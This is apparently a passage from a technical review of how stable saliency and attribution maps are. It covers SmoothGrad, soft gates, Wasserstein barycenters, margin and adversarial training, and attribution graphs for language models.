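The fixed-gate map can be very wrong about changes in layer normalisation, which rescales each token by the mean and spread of its own activations. Suppose a token's activations average zero and all grow by 10%. Their spread also grows by 10%, so the layer's output stays the same, and the gradient correctly predicts no change. The fixed-gate map predicts a 10% increase because it holds the mean and spread constant.

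Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the fixed-gate map with the gradient on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a transformer called PVT. They left its smooth gates and attention weights unchanged, so the maps differed only in whether they included the derivatives of these multipliers. The fixed-gate map better predicted the effect of replacing patches of the image, with an average infidelity of 6.3 compared with 8.9 for the gradient. But it was no more stable under small random noise. The largest change in the map, as a fraction of the map's length, averaged 1.07 for the fixed-gate map and 1.03 for the gradient.

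The same test gave $0.95$ for the plain gradient of a ResNet-50 and $0.90$ for a VGG's, both of which use ReLUs. The transformer's saliency map was therefore about as unstable as theirs, although the three networks differ in much more than their activation functions.

### ReLU and smooth networks compared

Myana and colleagues tested more networks, but with integrated gradients instead of the plain saliency map. Their aim was to make this method more stable. At each step along the line from a black image to the photograph, their version takes the change in the output and divides it among the features in the proportions

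$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$. A larger temperature $\tau$ makes the shares more equal.

To measure stability, they took 100 ImageNet photographs, added 50 random perturbations of up to $0.1$ per pixel value to each, and recorded the largest change in the attributions. They report this change directly, divided by the length of the perturbation (a Lipschitz estimate), and as a ratio of the relative change in the attributions to the relative change in the image. They also attacked the attributions while keeping the predicted class the same. Ordinary integrated gradients gave these results, where lower numbers mean more stable attributions:

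| Network | Activation | Largest change | Lipschitz estimate | Relative change | Relative change, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 0.69 | 0.031 | 30 | 117 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU, with smooth attention blocks | 0.90 | 0.035 | 23 | 41 |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 0.35 | 0.011 | 19 | 65 |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 0.66 | 0.015 | 134 | 66 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 0.47 | 0.012 | 21 | 52 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 0.64 | 0.017 | 42 | 78 |

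The two ReLU-based networks score worst on the first two measures. But the largest change depends on the overall size of the attributions, which varies between networks. The Lipschitz estimate depends on that too, and also on the size of the image. Dividing the largest change by the Lipschitz estimate gives perturbation lengths of about 22 to 45, which correspond to images roughly 224 to 448 pixels wide. The ReLU-based networks apparently received the smallest images, so their changes were divided by the shortest perturbations.

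The relative measures correct for the size of the attributions. On these measures, the activation function does not predict how the networks rank. Under random noise, the most stable and least stable networks both use SiLU. Under attack, one of the two ReLU-based networks is the most stable and the other is the least stable.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function is therefore not enough to stabilise attributions. ReLU may still have an effect, since the networks also differ in architecture, training and image size. When Mehrpanah and colleagues varied only the activation function, the smoother one gave less grainy maps. The figures may also not carry over to plain saliency maps, because they come from integrated gradients. Here that method averages gradients over 200 points, which partly evens out single gate switches, and multiplies the result by the pixel values.

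Myana and colleagues report that their method improves stability as much on ReLU-based networks as on smooth ones. Much of the improvement is a matter of scale, because the method spreads each step's output change over more than 100,000 features, which makes individual attributions tiny. For ViT-Base, the largest change fell about 1,600-fold, but the relative change fell only fourfold. Perfectly equal shares would be completely stable but would not show which features matter. At the temperature they chose, $\tau = 3$, the pixel ranking still did about as well as the best competing methods in tests that add or remove pixels by importance.

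### Fixed-gate paths in language models

Language model researchers use fixed gates for a different purpose, to trace how a model arrives at its next word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic build "attribution graphs" for single prompts. They first train a transcoder, a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons, which are the layers that process each token separately. The transcoder approximates these layers' output using a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then hold the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation layers at their values for the prompt.

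With these multipliers fixed, the effect of a feature $s$ on the pre-activation of a later feature $t$ is linear:

$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } t = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is a sum over all the linear paths between them, through attention heads and skip connections. This is gradient times input with fixed gates, applied between features instead of from pixels to a score. The effects on a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation, provided that they include correction terms for what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

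One graph shows how a model completes the fictional name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main routes lead from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and then to the answer. The team checked such graphs by switching features off in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching it off. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* builds the same kind of graph for any model with trained transcoders.

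Fixed multipliers describe the computation on one prompt, but they are less reliable for predicting the effect of a change. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to their linearised model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about $0.8$, but the differences grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect this is because the linearised model freezes normalisation, which would otherwise counteract growth in the activations.

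Freezing attention also removes the query and key terms, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally" but leaves out how the model found that word. The team says this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

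*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) supplies part of what is missing. Before the softmax, an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If each token's vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features, one from each token. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in these heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead.

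The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing tokens. It also loses some of the linearity that made the original graphs exact. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so the team now places features at every layer and no longer uses transcoders. Effects through the multilayer perceptrons are therefore ordinary gradients again, which the team warns may hold only very close to the prompt in question.

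*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) also examines why each head attends where it does. Its method, ACC++, looks for the small part of each token's vector that causes one token to attend to another. It needs only one forward pass and no substitute model.

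## Does averaging over noisy inputs give a stable map?

If a saliency map jumps when the input crosses a gate boundary, one remedy is to average the maps on both sides. SmoothGrad does this with random noise. It makes $n$ noisy copies of the input, computes the saliency map of each, and takes the mean:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

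Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that if the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances, a local average is more informative than the value at a single point. The averaged map does change more slowly with the input. The noise level $\sigma$, the number of noisy copies and the averaging method determine how much more slowly it changes and what it describes.

### What averaging does to the paths

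The path weights are the same for every noisy copy, so the average acts only on the path indicators:

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] = \sum_{p\,:\,x_i\to f} W_p\;\mathbb E\big[\Gamma_p(x+\varepsilon)\big] .$$

In a ReLU network, the average indicator is the fraction of noisy copies in which every unit along the path is active. Averaging therefore counts each path in proportion to this fraction, rather than fully or not at all.

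In the worked network at $(1,\ 0.95)$, noise of $\sigma = 0.05$ leaves $a_2$ on in 76% of the copies. If the other three gates stay on, the average map is

$$0.76\,(8,-6) + 0.24\,(1,1) = (6.32,\ -4.32).$$

At the swapped input $(0.95,\ 1)$ the proportions reverse and the average is $(2.68,\ -0.68)$. The two maps are now $5.1$ apart instead of $9.9$. More noise brings them closer together:

| $\sigma$ | Average map at $(1,\ 0.95)$ | Average map at $(0.95,\ 1)$ | Distance |
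|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8, −6) | (1, 1) | 9.9 |
| 0.05 | (6.32, −4.32) | (2.68, −0.68) | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | (5.47, −3.47) | (3.53, −1.53) | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | (4.99, −2.99) | (4.01, −2.01) | 1.4 |

Letting $b_2$ switch as well changes the first average at $\sigma = 0.05$ only slightly, to $(6.35,\ -4.20)$.

Averaging turns the jump at the boundary into a slope in any ReLU network. Two inputs a distance $d$ apart have overlapping distributions of noisy copies, and the more these overlap, the more similar the average maps must be. If no single map in the network has length greater than $G$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the two average maps differ by at most about $0.8\,G\,d/\sigma$, whereas plain saliency maps can differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are.

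For photographs this guarantee is weak. Noise of 1% of the pixel range on each of the 150,528 values of a $224 \times 224$ colour image moves the image a distance of $26\sigma$ when $\sigma$ is 15% of that range, and the bound then allows the map to change completely. But the same noise typically changes the expected gate of a single first-layer unit (the fraction of copies in which the unit is on) by no more than about $0.03$. A perturbation designed to push that unit can change it several times as much.

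Averaging over noisy inputs does not change the path weights, so it cannot remove artifacts that come from them. For example, if the gates stay fixed, the checkerboard pattern produced by strided convolutions is the same in the saliency map of every noisy copy, and averaging more copies does not remove it.

### The gradient of a blurred network

Averaging the gradient gives the same result as averaging the network's output and then differentiating:

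$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla \tilde f_\sigma(x), \qquad \tilde f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big] .$$

Sarpong and Commey state that this exchange is valid if the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial, a condition ReLU networks easily meet. SmoothGrad with unlimited samples is therefore the exact saliency map of a blurred network $\tilde f_\sigma$, not of the network that made the prediction. In the worked network with the other gates on, the two have similar scores at $(1,\ 0.95)$, $4.37$ for the blurred network and $4.30$ for the original.

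The average also has a meaning in terms of the original network. For Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every feature, an identity known as Stein's lemma states that

$$\mathbb E\big[\delta\, f(x+\delta)\big] = \sigma^2\, \mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\delta)\big] .$$

Dividing the covariance between the score and the noise by $\sigma^2$ gives the slope of a least-squares regression of the score on the noise. The average map therefore contains the coefficients of the best linear prediction of how the score responds to random changes of size $\sigma$. The plain gradient gives these coefficients for infinitely small changes.

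Both facts depend on keeping the signs when averaging. Smilkov and colleagues' formula averages the signed maps, and absolute values can be taken afterward. Sarpong and Commey also give a version that averages absolute values, which they point out is not the gradient of any smoothed model. At $(0.95,\ 1)$ in the worked network, the derivative for $x_2$ is $1$ in 76% of the copies and $-6$ in the rest. The signed average is $-0.68$, while the average of the absolute values is $2.20$. Since $2.20$ is more than three times $0.68$, averaging absolute values overstates how important $x_2$ is to the blurred network. A feature whose derivative is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability would score $1$ by this method, although raising it has no effect on average.

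### How many copies

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes the expected SmoothGrad map from the empirical one, which averages over $n$ samples. Only the expected map is the gradient of the blurred network. The empirical map adds a random error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

With one switching gate in the worked network, the derivative for $x_1$ is either $8$ or $1$, with a standard deviation of $3.0$ over the noise. The average of 50 copies has a typical error of $0.42$, and reducing that error tenfold would take 5,000 copies. Two runs of SmoothGrad on the same input with fresh noise typically differ by $0.6$ in this entry. Reusing the same noise removes that difference, but the map still jumps as the input changes. Each copy has its own boundaries, so a 50-copy average jumps about 50 times as often, and each jump is a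 fiftieth of the size.

Deep networks need more copies because the maps of their noisy copies have less in common. Suppose that any two of these maps have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, and that each consists of a shared part and an unrelated part. Two independent averages of $n$ copies then have a similarity of

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho} .$$

If $\rho$ is $0.1$, this is $0.53$ for 10 copies, $0.85$ for 50 and $0.98$ for 500. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples, but they judged this by eye, and a map can look stable while the ranking of its pixels still varies from run to run.

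### How much noise

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, which they found sharpens the maps while keeping the structure of the image. They judged this too by eye, on the Inception network, and add that the best level depends on the image. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad gave consistently more coherent maps than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. It helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. The researchers could not explain why the background mattered, but said that noise may affect some textures more than others.

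Too little noise leaves the jumps in place, while too much makes the average include kinds of inputs that the network never saw in training. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) observe in *AdaptGrad* that people usually set $\sigma$ by hand or by a rule of thumb, and that the smoothing adds noise of its own, which they connect with samples that fall outside the valid range. At $\sigma = 15\%$, a mid-grey pixel almost never leaves the range, but a pixel at 90% brightness leaves it in a quarter of the noisy copies, and a black or white pixel in half of them. An image with a plain white background therefore has about half its background out of range in every copy.

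The preprint *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some noise remains even at SmoothGrad's theoretical limit. Sampling error is zero there, so more samples cannot remove the noise. Out-of-range samples may cause part of it, and patterns in the path weights would have the same effect.

The regression view suggests that a more principled choice is to set $\sigma$ to the size of the changes that matter to the user. Even at that size, independent noise on every pixel resembles sensor noise more than a fading lesion or a moving storm, and Essafouri and colleagues call it "physically uninformed" for weather maps.

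### Averaging gates instead of maps

SmoothGrad with 50 copies costs 50 forward and 50 backward passes, and it recomputes products of weights that never change. In the matrix form of the gradient, only the gate matrices are random:

$$\mathbb E[\nabla f] = W_3\; \mathbb E\big[D_2\, W_2\, D_1\big]\; W_1 \;\approx\; W_3\; \mathbb E[D_2]\; W_2\; \mathbb E[D_1]\; W_1 .$$

The last step replaces the average of a product with a product of averages. The network for handwritten digits then needs only one expected gate for each of its 1,500 hidden units, instead of an average indicator for each of its 98 billion paths. Once the expected gates are known, ordinary backpropagation needs a single backward pass, with these gates in place of the zeros and ones. For a first-layer unit, the expected gate is exactly $\Phi\big(z/(\sigma\lVert w\rVert)\big)$. For later layers, one can estimate it by running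 noisy copies of the input forward and counting how often each unit is on, which needs no backward passes.

SmoothDiff belongs to this family. It uses automatic differentiation to decompose a network's expected Jacobian, the average of its full table of derivatives, across the layers, and smooths only the non-linear parts. Hill and colleagues, who developed the method, present it as a way to avoid SmoothGrad's trade-off between precision and computing time, and report a more than 100-fold speedup.

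That figure presumably compares the methods at high precision. Any such method needs at least one forward and one backward pass, so it can be at most about 50 times faster than SmoothGrad with 50 copies. A speedup of more than a hundredfold implies that SmoothGrad was run with hundreds of copies or more. With 20 copies, the speedup would be smaller.

The approximation is good in the worked network. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the expected gates of $a_2$ and $b_2$ are $0.76$ and $0.93$, and the other two units are almost always on. Backpropagating with these values gives $(6.23,\ -4.08)$, compared with the exact average of $(6.35,\ -4.20)$.

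### Gates that switch together

The small error comes from the path through $a_2$ and $b_2$. Both units are on in 74% of the copies, but multiplying the expected gates gives 70%. In general,

$$\mathbb E[g_1 g_2] = \mathbb E[g_1]\,\mathbb E[g_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2),$$

and the product of averages leaves out the covariance.

The error from multiplying expected gates can be much larger. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ at $x = 0$, the second unit is on exactly when the first is, and noise turns both on half the time. The true average derivative is therefore $1/2$, but multiplying the expected gates gives $1/4$. With ten such units in a row, the true average is still $1/2$, but the product is about $0.001$. The product can also be too large. If two gates are each on half the time but never together, it gives the path a weight of $1/4$, although the path is never on.

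Real networks lie in between. A unit in a wide layer adds up many signals, so a single gate below it has little effect on the unit's own gate. But the noise reaches all the units from the same input, and small covariances between gates can add up along a path through many layers. When neighbouring gates tend to agree, multiplying their averages gives long paths too little weight.

### Soft gates

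Satkiewicz and colleagues avoid sampling altogether. They run the network forward as usual and change only the backward pass, where each ReLU's gate becomes a smooth function of the pre-activation it already has:

$$g = \mathbf 1[z>0] \quad\longrightarrow\quad \tilde g = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\tau}\right).$$

They derive this from a unit that follows batch normalisation. If its pre-activation varies around $z$ like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\tau$ when the input varies, its expected gate is $\Phi(z/\tau)$. If the pre-activations also vary independently of one another, backpropagating the soft gates approximates the average map. This independence assumption fails for gates that switch together. They consider it less plausible in networks with attention and layer normalisation, and leave those multipliers unchanged.

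The experiments use a temperature $\tau$ of $0.6$ for every ReLU, and a similar rule with a temperature of $0.3$ softens max pooling. One shared value cannot match the noise each unit would receive, which depends on the unit's weights. It also makes the map depend on the scale of the weights. In the worked network, $a_2$ has a pre-activation of $0.05$ at $(1,\ 0.95)$ and a soft gate of $0.53$. The tenfold rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged raises the soft gate to $0.80$. SmoothGrad gives $0.76$ in both cases, because $\sigma \lVert w \rVert$ grows by the same factor as $z$. Batch normalisation limits this problem by keeping pre-activations on a similar scale.

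Softplus explanations use nearly the same gates, but they also change the forward pass, which more than doubled the output in the worked network. Soft gates leave the output and all the pre-activations unchanged, but with two or more layers, the map they produce need not be the gradient of any function.

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested their maps on the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG11 and the transformer PVT. They replaced gradients with the new maps in four procedures: the plain map, SmoothGrad, FusionGrad (which adds noise to the weights as well as the input), and a procedure that changes the image step by step in the direction of the map. They used five measures for each combination of network and procedure, giving 60 comparisons. The new maps were better in 46, worse in 7 and not clearly different in 7, based on 95% confidence intervals for the average difference.

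The transformer kept its original gates, so only the convolutional networks test soft gates. There the new maps did better in 33 of 40 comparisons and worse in 2. The comparisons overlap a good deal, since they share the same images, networks and backward rules, so 33 is not the weight of evidence that 33 separate experiments would have. These are some of the averages for ResNet-50:

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Largest change under noise (lower is better) |
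|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Soft gates | 6.0 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad with soft gates | 8.1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 66.8 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

Focus measures how much of the map falls on the target-class images in a mosaic. Faithfulness correlation compares the importance of image patches with the effect of changing them. Infidelity depends on the scale of a map's values as well as their pattern, so part of the fall from $83$ to $6$ may come from scale. Faithfulness correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, improved less.

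The last column is the most direct measure of stability. A single backward pass with soft gates made the map about eight times as stable as the gradient, while SmoothGrad reduced the largest change by only a third. Adding SmoothGrad to the soft gates made the map less stable. Fresh noise in every run would explain this, because the sampling error would then be larger than the remaining instability. But soft gates at $\tau = 0.6$ may also blur more heavily than SmoothGrad's noise does, so the comparison does not isolate sampling error.

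The step-by-step procedure gave the lowest infidelity, $5.4$ on ResNet-50, but did less well on a test of whether the map changes when the target class changes. With soft gates, the images it produces for the class "ostrich" develop visible necks and beaks where there was no ostrich. This helps show what the network associates with a class, but it is a reason for caution when inferring what the network found in the original photograph.

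A soft-gate map takes about as long to compute as a plain gradient. The step-by-step version, with its usual five steps, takes about five times as long.

### Stability against fidelity

Ye and Farnia (2025) prove in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that smoothing involves a trade-off. They call a map stable if it changes little for a given image when the training data change, which is different from resistance to input noise. Their stability error is the largest expected change in the map's distance from the average map over all training sets when one training example is replaced.

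For the plain gradient, the bound on this error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of training examples. For SmoothGrad, the bound gains a factor

$$\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(1+\beta c)},$$

where $K$ depends on the sizes of the weight matrices, $\beta$ on how sharply the training loss curves, and $c$ on the step size. More smoothing thus gives a better guarantee. The exponent is below $1$, so the improvement is slower than the factor of $1/\sigma$ that the paper's introduction announces. The theorems assume a training loss without kinks and step sizes that shrink over time.

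The drawback of smoothing is that it moves the map away from the plain gradient. Ye and Farnia call this distance fidelity error and bound it by $\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of features and $\Lambda$ again depends on the weights. For an individual ReLU network, no bound of this form can hold at every input. Just beside the line $x_1 = x_2$ in the worked network, averaging over even very faint noise changes the map from $(8,-6)$ to about $(4.5,-2.5)$.

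They tested both halves of the trade-off on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by training two networks on separate halves of the data. As $\sigma$ rose, the two networks' maps moved closer together and each moved further from its own plain gradient. Smoothing also makes maps shorter, which alone would reduce the distance between them, so measures that ignore length are more informative. For two ResNet-50 networks, each trained on 500,000 ImageNet images, noise of 15% and 100 samples gave these changes:

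| Similarity of the two networks' maps | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | 0.163 | 0.227 |
| Overlap of the top 500 pixels (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set) | 0.061 | 0.122 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap, but the two maps still share only about a fifth of their 500 most important pixels. The overlap between a ResNet-50 and a transformer called Swin-T rose from $0.025$ to $0.068$. Structural similarity did not always improve. It stayed at $0.201$ for the gradients of Swin-T and ConvNeXt, another recent network, and fell slightly for their integrated gradients. Woerl and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad maps can still highlight different image features after different training runs. Smoothing over the input can do little about differences in the path weights, which change with every new training run.

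Ye and Farnia conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on whether the map is used to trace a misclassification, which requires fidelity, or to learn about a phenomenon, which requires stability.

Fidelity error, though, uses the plain gradient as its standard, as does the explanation gap of Mehrpanah and colleagues. In the worked network at $(1,\ 0.95)$, smoothing with $\sigma = 0.05$ moves the map $2.4$ away from the gradient. But when one feature changes by $0.2$ in either direction, the smoothed map's prediction has a mean squared error of $0.37$, compared with $0.64$ for the gradient's.

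### Features that move

Averaging pixel by pixel works well if noise makes each pixel of the map vary around a fixed value. Essafouri and colleagues object that in their weather model, noise moves the bright features, so averaging smears them out. The same thing happens in the max-pooling example, where the two maps $(2,-1,0)$ and $(0,2,-1)$ contain the same pattern one pixel apart, but their average $(1,\ 0.5,\ -0.5)$ does not contain it.

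Their alternative, WassersteinGrad, averages positions instead of brightness. It takes the absolute values of each noisy map and divides them by their sum, so that every map becomes a distribution $\mu_i$ of one unit of weight over the grid. It then looks for the distribution that is closest to all of them:

$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_2^2(\mu, \mu_i) .$$

Here $W_2^2$ is the smallest possible total of weight moved times squared distance when turning one distribution into the other. The solution is called a Wasserstein barycenter. Finding it exactly would take too long on a large grid, so the method adds a term that makes the problem easier to solve but slightly blurs the result.

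Suppose one noisy map has all its weight on the second of five pixels and another has it on the fourth:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the two maps | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| Barycenter, without the extra blur | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

If both peaks come from one feature that has shifted position, the barycenter recovers a single sharp peak. But if the network relies on the second pixel in one noisy copy of the input and on the fourth in the other, the barycenter highlights a pixel that was not highlighted in either map. The ordinary average is then the more accurate summary, and it is still the gradient of the blurred network. Choosing between the two depends on whether the features really move, and the displacement measurements leave some doubt about that.

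Essafouri and colleagues compared the methods on their 100 heavy-rain events, using 20 noisy copies with noise of 20% of the field's range. They measured stability with two local Lipschitz estimates, one for the size of the change in the map and one, based on cosine similarity, for the change in its pattern. The barycenter had the lowest values on both. Its cosine-based estimate was about 21 times lower than SmoothGrad's in one-hour forecasts, and the barycenter was still the most stable method in five-hour forecasts.

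Some of this gain arises because broad maps without negative values resemble one another whatever the network does. Dropping the sign cannot explain all of it, since VarGrad, which maps the variance of the noisy gradients and so has no negative values either, scored $2.3$ on the cosine-based measure, about the same as SmoothGrad's $2.1$. But VarGrad's maps were the most concentrated of the established methods in one-hour forecasts, whereas the barycenter's were less concentrated than any other method's. Blurring the absolute SmoothGrad map to the barycenter map's breadth would show how much of the 21-fold gain comes from transport.

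The team measured faithfulness by removing the most important points and seeing how the forecast changed. In five-hour forecasts, the barycenter scored slightly higher than SmoothGrad, $0.762$ versus $0.757$, with standard errors of about $0.016$. It took $1.96$ times as long to compute. All these results come from one weather model and one pair of quantities.

The barycenter cannot show whether stronger wind at a point would raise or lower the rain forecast, because taking absolute values discards the sign. The team's second version restores the sign by multiplying the barycenter by the plain gradient at the original input. This map is much more concentrated, and in the five-hour forecasts it was the most concentrated of all. But because the plain gradient is not smoothed, the map still jumps when a gate switches at the original input.

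## Can training, or reporting only some paths, give a stable map?

Averaging over noise smooths the jumps in a saliency map but does not change the network's gates or weights. One alternative is to train the network so that fewer gates switch near real inputs. Another is to keep the network and report only some of its paths.

### Training for larger region margins

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, made the region margin, the distance from an input to the nearest gate switch, part of the training objective:

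$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \left[ \mathcal L\big(f(x), y\big) - \lambda \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert\nabla z_j(x)\rVert} \right].$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the margin counts. This objective is hard to optimise, partly because the inner minimum involves only one hidden unit per example. They therefore replaced the margin term with a penalty, averaged in their tuned digit networks over all hidden units:

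$$\lVert\nabla z_j\rVert^2 + C\,\max(0,\ 1-|z_j|) .$$

The first part keeps each pre-activation from changing quickly with the input. The second part pushes each pre-activation at least $1$ away from zero, on either side. If every $|z_j|$ is at least $1$, the margin is at least $1$ divided by the largest $\lVert\nabla z_j\rVert$.

Within the margin the gradient is exactly constant. Beyond it, a switch at unit $j$ still changes the gradient by $\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\nabla z_j$. The penalty shrinks $\nabla z_j$ but does not stop the weights into the output from growing.

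On handwritten digits, a fully connected network gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Median margin | Distinct regions among 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| With penalty, $C = 0.25$ | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| With penalty, $C = 1$ | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median margin grew about 15-fold with no visible loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. But the margin is still small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of $0.0297$ means changing every pixel by a quarter of a grey level, about the size of the rounding error in an ordinary image file.

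The benefit under random noise is larger than this guarantee suggests, because noise rarely points straight at a boundary. If the nearest boundary belongs to a first-layer unit and the noise is $0.01$ per pixel, the chance that this unit switches is 48%, 18% and 0.15% at the three median margins.

In the 97% network, some regions contained images of different digits, such as a 1 and a 7. Two such images have exactly the same saliency map for every class, so the map cannot show why the network tells them apart.

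The evidence for larger networks is weaker. Lee and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on photographs of 256 kinds of object. Computing the margins would have taken too long, so they measured how much the gradient changed between an image and random images near it. Accuracy stayed at about 81%, and the median change fell by only 6%, though the largest fell by 28%. Because they measured the absolute change, some of the drop could come from gradients becoming shorter without becoming steadier.

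The penalty requires the input gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues estimated it from three randomly chosen pixels per step, which kept training on digits to a little over twice the usual time. The method does not directly cover max pooling, so they suggest average pooling or strided convolutions instead. However, Herdt and colleagues found that strided convolutions can add a checkerboard pattern to the map.

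### Adversarial training with smoother feature maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi start from a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is the activation function. Its saliency map is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, so for two nearby inputs

$$\lVert M(x') - M(x)\rVert \;\le\; \max_z |H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert .$$

The map is stable if the activation function has little curvature and the weights are small. The bound assumes that $H$ has a second derivative, which ReLU lacks at zero, where its slope jumps. It also doesn't cover how the gates of several layers combine. The bound is a reason to look for training methods that reduce curvature, but it doesn't prove that any particular method stabilises the map of a deep ReLU network.

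They tested adversarial training, which at each step searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed image. They added a smoothing block to some of these networks, after the first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block blurs each channel of the layer's output, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the unblurred output.

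They compared three networks on each of three data sets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Sparsity is the Gini index of the map, which is $0$ if all pixels have equal values and close to $1$ if a single pixel has all the weight. Output-side instability is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the class scores, over small perturbations that keep the predicted class.

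| Data set | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output-side instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output-side instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
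| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output-side instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable under input noise, with higher structural similarity between the maps of clean and noisy images. Smoothing raised that similarity further, most clearly on Imagenette.

Adversarial training worsened output-side stability on all three data sets. Smoothing with a Gaussian filter reversed most of this loss on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10, and it never returned the plain gradient to the level of ordinary training. A mean filter reached that level on Imagenette, with a score of $2.52$.

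The output-side measure is hard to interpret here because it divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, which adversarial training is meant to keep small. If the map changes half as much as before and the scores change a third as much, the measure rises by 50% even though the map has become more stable.

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 1 to 5, without telling them which network each map came from. On whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, the students' average ratings were $2.08$ for ordinary training, $2.99$ for adversarial training and $3.33$ with smoothing. Their average ratings for trust in the classification were $2.02$, $3.08$ and $3.14$, in the same order. However, the networks they trusted more make about twice as many errors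 on clean images from these two data sets. The ratings show that the maps look more convincing, but they are not evidence that the predictions deserve more trust.

Retraining changes a network's weights, its gates and often its predictions, so the new map explains only the new network, not the original. Woerl and colleagues found that even ordinary retraining from a new random start can change a map a great deal. A hospital that retrains to get a steadier map has to replace its classifier, possibly with a less accurate one. These limits also apply to training with a smoothed ReLU.

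### Keeping the units that support a class

Lim and colleagues leave the network unchanged and explain a prediction by a subset of its hidden units. Their algorithm starts at the last hidden layer and works down:

1. Multiply each unit's activation by its effect on every class score, counting only routes through units already kept.
2. Apply softmax across the classes and take the value for the target class as the unit's importance.
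3. Keep the most important units, up to a maximum number called the width, if their importance exceeds $1$ divided by the number of classes.
4. Repeat one layer further down, for a number of layers called the depth.

A unit that raises every class score equally reaches the threshold but does not exceed it, so the algorithm drops it. The algorithm uses the ordinary gradient below the last layer it visits. The final map is the input multiplied by the sum of the remaining path weights, which makes it a partial version of gradient times input.

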